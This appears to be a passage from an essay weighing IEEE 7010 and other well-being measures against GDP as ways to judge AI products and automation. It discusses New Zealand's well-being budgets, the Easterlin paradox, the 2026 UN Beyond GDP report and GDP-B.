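A long list of indicators makes it even easier to avoid failing. Suppose the company tracks twenty unrelated indicators, none of which the robot affects, and tests each at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each indicator has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a false improvement, so there is about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) that at least one will show an improvement the company could advertise.

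Bhutan's screening tool has faults, but it does have a pass mark. IEEE could still let affected people choose the measures while asking companies to state, before collecting any data, their main indicators and the results that would make them withdraw a product. A board would need something like this to enforce the social targets that Havens wants chief executives to meet.

National indicators are a poor way to judge most products, because a single product's effect is too small to detect. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 50 million get the robot and each becomes a full point more satisfied with life on a ten-point scale, which would be an enormous effect. The national average would rise by 0.0002 points, but a survey of 10,000 people typically has a margin of error of about 0.04 points, 200 times as large. IEEE 7010 sensibly lets companies adapt national survey questions and put them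 to users and a comparison group. This method works less well for a product that nearly everyone uses, because the few people who don't are probably unusual in other ways.

The procedure also does little about Havens's main worry, automation. The committee lists unemployment and inequality among the effects that makers should consider, and asks them to consider whether to build in restrictions. Under IEEE 7010, the maker of the legal software in Havens's Atlanta story would have had to count the ten junior associates as affected and record their job losses under work, but the lawyer would still have saved about $250,000 in the first year by replacing them.

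### Human rights as the floor

The committee warns that people can misuse any metric, including a well-being metric, to justify violating human rights. Its examples are ethnic cleansing to preserve a nation's culture, which the chapter counts as an aspect of well-being, and imprisoning or killing journalists to keep a government stable. Bhutan's treatment of the Lhotshampa shows that the first danger is real.

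The committee points out that GDP has the same problem, because forced labour can raise it. The chapter's claim that forced labour represents 9 to 56 percent of GDP in various countries seems to be a misreading. In the International Labour Organization's 2012 estimate, 56 percent of victims were in Asia and the Pacific, and 9 percent were in Latin America.

IEEE answers that human rights should be "the floor, and not the ceiling". A maker would first rule out any design that violates rights, however much it improved average well-being, and then compare the rest. This gives the guidance a firmer basis for rejecting a product than any of its indicators. A companion robot that secretly recorded residents' conversations would fail even if all the residents reported being happier. The rule doesn't help with harms that violate nobody's rights, such as ordinary loneliness.

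IEEE 7010 is less clear on this point. According to Schiff and colleagues, it covers human rights through indicators in its government domain. A dashboard would show a poor result on those indicators alongside good results in other domains, and a company could treat it as one consideration among many. A company that took the chapter seriously would check rights separately before starting on the dashboard.

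### Who has used it

There is little public evidence that anyone has used IEEE 7010. When Schiff and colleagues presented it in 2020, they said there were no case studies yet and worked through hypothetical ones on self-driving cars and healthcare robots. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, but that doesn't show that anyone has applied it. IEEE Standards Association's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, a group formed to spread IEEE 7010, proposes guides and workshops but names no company that has adopted it. Some companies may have used it privately, since they don't have to report it.

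IEEE began a follow-on project, P7010.1, in November 2021 to help organisations apply the procedure to their social and environmental targets. It will not settle the complaint about vagueness, because the new document "does not set metrics for measurement and/or reporting", according to IEEE Standards Association's *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)*. Wishart (2025), in *IEEE SSIT Standards Committee Meeting #79 Minutes*, recorded that the project was late, that two more years had been requested and that a ballot was expected in 2026. At the same meeting, which Havens attended as IEEE staff, the chair said she was looking for examples of organisations piloting or adopting standards of this general type. IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, which is recent enough to include a standard published in 2026, still lists P7010.1 as unfinished.

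*Ethically Aligned Design* announced a programme to certify AI products. That programme's successor, IEEE CertifAIEd, assesses transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, but a company can earn its mark without showing that its product improves anyone's well-being.

In 2023 the IEEE Standards Association published *Prioritizing People and Planet as the Metrics for Responsible AI*, which draws on the experience of a dozen practitioners. According to *IEEE Publishes Paper* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, it covers how organisations can choose, apply and scale up such metrics, and recommends that they hold themselves accountable to performance indicators beyond financial ones. *Unveiling a Sustainable Future*, a summary from the Brussels AI institute FARI, says the paper calls for companies to start with the well-being of their own employees.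 That may be a practical way to interest managers, but measuring employees' well-being reveals little about how a company's AI affects everyone else.

IEEE's newest work comes closer to the companion robot. Its 2026 recommended practice, IEEE 7014.1, deals with AI partners that imitate empathy.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot, much as an IEEE 7010 dashboard might. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. However, the researchers did not assign people to heavier or lighter use, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The experiment also lacked the comparison group IEEE 7010 recommends, because everyone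 in it used the chatbot.

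## Economists' objections and the evidence on them

Economists have argued for decades about the measures Havens favours, and most of their objections apply to his case against GDP, though no economist seems to have responded to him by name.

### Firms pursue profit, not GDP

The lawyer in Havens's Atlanta talk would save money by replacing his associates with software. The amount depends on salaries, taxes and the price of the software, and it would be the same if the government stopped measuring GDP. To change the lawyer's mind, somebody has to change one of those amounts or make him pay a cost he now avoids.

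The best reply is that governments write the tax rules and watch GDP. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25 percent, but equipment and software at only about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. A firm may therefore buy a machine that is no better than the worker it replaces. A government that cared more about work than output might close that gap. But the three economists reached their conclusion with ordinary economic tools, so a government could do this without giving up GDP as a measure.

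Havens's other remedies act on the firm more directly. Social Value International, a network that promotes accounting for social effects, argues in *Why we need to address the foundations of accounting* that the real problem is company accounts, which leave out the costs companies impose on others. Some evidence suggests that reporting alone can change behaviour. From 2010, American law made listed companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that injuries at those mines fell by about 13 percent compared with other mines, while productivity fell slightly. Safety is an easier case than automation, though, because few investors want to own a dangerous mine, while many would welcome a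 cut in a company's wage bill.

Havens's proposal to dismiss chief executives who miss social targets would change incentives most. Companies have so far tried only a mild version. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) found that about half of the hundred largest American companies tied some executive pay to social or environmental goals. Where companies disclosed the weight of these goals, it was usually between 1.5 and 3 percent of total pay. IEEE's design procedure is weaker still, because it is voluntary and does not change prices. It would affect the lawyer only if a regulator, an insurer or his clients insisted on it.

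So the strongest remedy doesn't require a new national statistic. National measures could still matter if they changed what governments do, and New Zealand is the best test of whether they do.

The New Zealand Treasury introduced its Living Standards Framework, a set of well-being measures, in 2011. In 2019 a Labour-led government presented what it called a well-being budget. According to the OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora framework*, officials used the framework's dashboard to draw up twelve possible priorities, then cut them to five after consulting experts and ministries. The budget committed $1.9 billion to mental health over several years, a real but modest change at about half a percent of the central government's annual spending. The five priorities included building a productive nation but not slowing automation.

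Nobody could easily tell what the money achieved. The New Zealand Initiative, a free-market think tank, complained in *Delivering Wellbeing* that the budget gave little detail on how the government would evaluate its programmes and contained hardly any cost-benefit analysis of large items. The government also froze the national statistics office's budget, even though it wanted to use better statistics to guide its decisions.

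A 2020 law then required finance ministers to state the well-being objectives behind their budgets, but let them choose the objectives. Pundit's *Why Wellbeing?* describes how, after a change of government, the 2025 budget statement listed three conventional aims (a more productive economy, better public services and balanced books) and declared that these were the well-being objectives. The government argued in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Public Finance Act Amendment Bill Strengthening Fiscal Responsibility* (2025) that the requirement had "added a layer of complexity". New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) set 1 July 2026 as the date for ending both the requirement and the Treasury's duty to publish a well-being report every four years.

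Less than two months before that date, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) named New Zealand's well-being budgets among its examples of "durable traction". The example now suggests that the budget rules were not durable, though the measurement has lasted better. In May 2026 New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, told other governments that all three countries still track health, housing, the environment and social connection and use the results in advice to ministers.

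Britain reports 59 well-being indicators, and the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising spending, includes guidance on taking well-being into account. At a July 2026 panel, according to a United Nations transcript, the moderator asked the British diplomat Grace Wood for an example of success. Wood described how officials had revised the indicators after the pandemic to focus more on unpaid care and the gender pay gap, but she didn't name a policy that had changed.

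### Growth and well-being mostly move together

If well-being rises with GDP, a government gains little from measuring well-being separately. Dimitri Zenghelis, an economist who himself wants to move beyond GDP, says in the Bennett School's *Beyond GDP* (2026) that countries with high GDP per person also tend to do well on infant mortality, democracy and gay rights.

The classic evidence against this view is Richard Easterlin's *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). It found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier between 1946 and 1970, although their incomes had risen a great deal. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their income against other people's, so a pay rise makes one person happier but has no such effect if everybody gets one.

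Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, had far more data, including surveys from more than 130 countries. They found that average life satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income:

life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

Under this relation, the same percentage increase in income goes with the same increase in satisfaction. Doubling a country's income per person, for example, goes with about half a point more satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, whether the country starts at $2,000 or $40,000. The relation was about as steep between countries as between people in one country. This counts against Easterlin's explanation, because if only relative income mattered, rich countries would be no happier than poor ones. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that satisfaction tended to rise as countries grew, though the evidence over time was noisier and they accepted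 that the United States was an exception.

In *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), Easterlin and O'Connor replied that their critics had confused booms and recessions with long-run growth. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, but they found no significant link over decades between how fast a country's economy grew and how much happier its people became.

In a newer study, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2025) suggest that surveys may miss gains in well-being because people's use of the rating scale changes over time. They used old American surveys that had asked people to rate both their present lives and their lives some years earlier. Suppose the average rating is 6.5 in both 1960 and 1965, but people in 1965 give their 1960 lives a 6. The average is flat, yet people think they have gained half a point, perhaps because they now expect more from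 a 6.5. After correcting for such shifts, Prati and Senik found that Americans' well-being had risen substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, broadly in line with GDP. The correction relies on memory, however, and may overstate the gains if people like to believe that their lives have improved.

If Prati and Senik are right, growth did make Americans better off, and life satisfaction surveys, one of the main alternatives to GDP, failed to show it over the long run. Both points would weaken Havens's case. The surveys would still be useful for comparing groups at the same moment, as IEEE 7010 recommends.

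The logarithm helps him, however, because it makes the distribution of AI's gains very important. Imagine ten people, nine who earn $30,000 and one who earns $330,000. AI then raises their total income by 14 percent, the upper figure in the PwC forecast that Havens cited, which is $84,000 here. If doubling an income adds half a point of satisfaction, the results are:

| What happens to the extra $84,000 | Change in total income | Change in average satisfaction |
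|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets $8,400 | +14% | +0.16 |
| Everyone's income rises by 14% | +14% | +0.09 |
| The richest person gets it all | +14% | +0.02 |
| The richest person gets it all, plus $15,000 that one of the others loses when AI takes over half their work | +14% | −0.03 |

GDP would treat all four cases alike. In the last one, one worker's loss of half a point outweighs the richest person's gain of about 0.19. The true loss would probably be larger if the worker lost the whole job. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, followed German workers over time and found that unemployment lowered their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain.

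The example assumes that the whole correlation between income and satisfaction is causal, which is doubtful. It also doesn't show that a government needs happiness surveys, because figures on who receives the income would have revealed the problem in the last two rows. Well-being measures are more useful for harms that have little to do with income, such as loneliness or the loss of a job that somebody liked.

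### Too many indicators to steer by

In March 2026, 58 economists, statisticians and sustainability experts wrote to the UN Secretary-General about the expert group's interim report. They said that not every well-being indicator could be a core measure of progress: "If all are deemed so, then none truly is." A finance minister with dozens of indicators can always find some that have improved, and has no agreed way to decide what to do when they conflict.

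The signatories, who included the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, proposed three core measures instead. Kovács (2026), in *Mi legyen a GDP-n túl?*, lists them as comprehensive wealth per person, GDP per person adjusted for social and environmental costs, and the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Comprehensive wealth is the value of everything that lets a country produce and live well in future, including its buildings, machines and natural resources, and its people's skills and health. One signatory, who blogs as eoinaldo, explained in *Beyond GDP* that GDP leaves out wealth because it measures income.

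Suppose a country fells a forest, sells the timber for $10 billion, spends $4 billion of that on training teachers and consumes the rest. GDP goes up, but wealth falls by about $6 billion, because the country has lost a $10 billion forest and gained perhaps $4 billion in skills. Economists call this change in wealth genuine savings, and a country whose genuine savings stay negative is living off its assets. In *Beyond GDP Without Wealth Accounting*, the blogger watttheecon suggests an even shorter dashboard, with an extended version of the Human Development Index to cover the present and genuine savings to cover the future.

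Wealth accounts would capture some of Havens's concerns. The World Bank values people's skills by their expected earnings, so if software took over junior lawyers' work, the value of those lawyers' skills would fall. But the value of the software would rise, perhaps by more, so total wealth could grow while the lawyers became poorer. The accounts would also miss loneliness almost completely.

The expert group published its final report in May 2026 and kept the longer list. Its fourteen members, who include Joseph Stiglitz, proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them taken from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Several measure things Havens has complained about for years, such as time spent on unpaid care, loneliness and the wealth share of the richest 1 percent. The group also wrote that AI could bring much faster productivity growth as well as mass unemployment and new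 weapons, and that judging it "by its contribution to GDP alone would be myopic".

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP conceded a good deal to the critics. It said a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall, and it recommended adding a few headline numbers to the 31 indicators. Its members could not agree on one, but they described two possibilities. The first adjusts household disposable income per person for how equally it is shared, which would at least separate the first row of the table above from the last. The second also makes deductions for poor health, pollution and so on, but researchers have not yet worked out suitable weights for most of them.

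Another weakness is that several of the group's indicators arrive two to four years late, whereas statisticians publish GDP every quarter. The delay matters for AI because by the time a government could use these indicators to judge a new chatbot, most people would have stopped using it.

The group asked governments to set up national dashboards by 2027 and use them in budgets and cost-benefit analysis. It asked much less of companies, urging them, along with universities, charities and the media, to support the indicators and debate the results. None of its recommendations would change a firm's reasons for automating.

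Governments welcomed the report in May, though often for reasons very different from Havens's. Many middle-income countries want measures that would qualify them for cheaper loans, while New Zealand, Canada and Australia said lending decisions should not be the main purpose. Russia called some of the subjective indicators questionable and insisted that GDP keep its leading role, according to a United Nations transcript. China asked for objective indicators to take priority. By September, governments, charities and others had made more than 160 submissions. They were still split over whether to have no headline number, a few or a single index, as United Nations (2026) reports. Talks resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia, with a General Assembly resolution still to negotiate.

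The best defence of a dashboard is that governments already use several numbers to guide policy. A finance minister watches inflation, unemployment and debt as well as GDP, and nobody proposes averaging them. That defence seems right for a handful of indicators, but 31 is a lot. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed thirteen responses to the report and found wide support for its aims, but also a worry that policymakers would go on using GDP without an equally clear alternative. The objection is weaker for a single product, because its maker can pick the two or three outcomes that matter most.

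### Repairing GDP instead

Some economists favor fixing GDP's omissions, many of which make technology look less valuable than it is. When people switched from buying film to taking free photos on their phones, they took far more pictures, but camera and film sales fell, which reduced GDP. A free chatbot that replaces a paid tutor has a similar effect.

In *GDP-B*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues (2019) proposed a companion measure to GDP that adds the benefits people get from free goods (the B stands for benefits). Since these goods have no price, the researchers ask how much people would have to be paid to give them up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tested this with nearly 3,000 American Facebook users. Each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return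 for a randomly chosen sum. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice for about one participant in 200 and checked that those who took the money stayed off the site. The sum at which half would leave was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Counting Facebook's benefits would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the method to AI. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), they reported that users of generative AI wanted $98 on average to go without it for a month. With about 82 million adult users in the United States, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of GDP.

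Economists who favour GDP-B think that GDP understates AI's benefits, while Havens thinks it hides AI's harms. Both can be true, even of the same product. A chatbot might save a tenant the cost of a lawyer's letter and leave a junior lawyer out of work and miserable, and GDP would miss both effects. GDP-B would capture only the tenant's benefit, because the researchers ask users what a product is worth to them but don't ask the people who lose by it.

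Users' own valuations can also mislead. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The typical user had wanted about $100 to do this, yet those who left became slightly happier. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok alone for four weeks, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. Many used it mainly because other students did. GDP-B would count TikTok as an average benefit of $59 per student. These findings are the strongest evidence for Havens's view that companies learn too little from what people click on and buy.

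Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who wrote *GDP: A Brief but Affectionate History* (2014), wants to improve GDP first and eventually replace it. In *Making the Future Count* (2017), she and Benjamin Mitra-Kahn suggested improving it by measuring intangible investment better, adjusting for the distribution of income and removing unproductive financial investment. The replacement would be a dashboard of six kinds of asset: physical, natural, human, intellectual, financial, and social and institutional. Her position is therefore closer to that of the 58 signatories than to that of people who only want to improve GDP.

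Official statisticians have begun to fix some of the problems. United Nations University's *Moving Beyond GDP* notes that the 2025 revision of the UN's accounting rules treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost and data as an asset. Free digital services will still fall largely outside GDP. Counting data as an asset could also worsen the problem Havens describes, because a company that tracks its customers to build a database would now add to national investment.

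Coyle's most distinctive proposal, which she develops in *The Measure of Progress* (2025), is to account for time. Digital services have moved work from paid employees to customers, who now book their own flights and do their own banking. GDP counts the travel agent's hour but not the customer's. Regular surveys of how people spend their days, and how much they enjoy each part, would show whether a service saved time or shifted work to customers. They could also show whether the hours AI frees go to family and rest or to more work.
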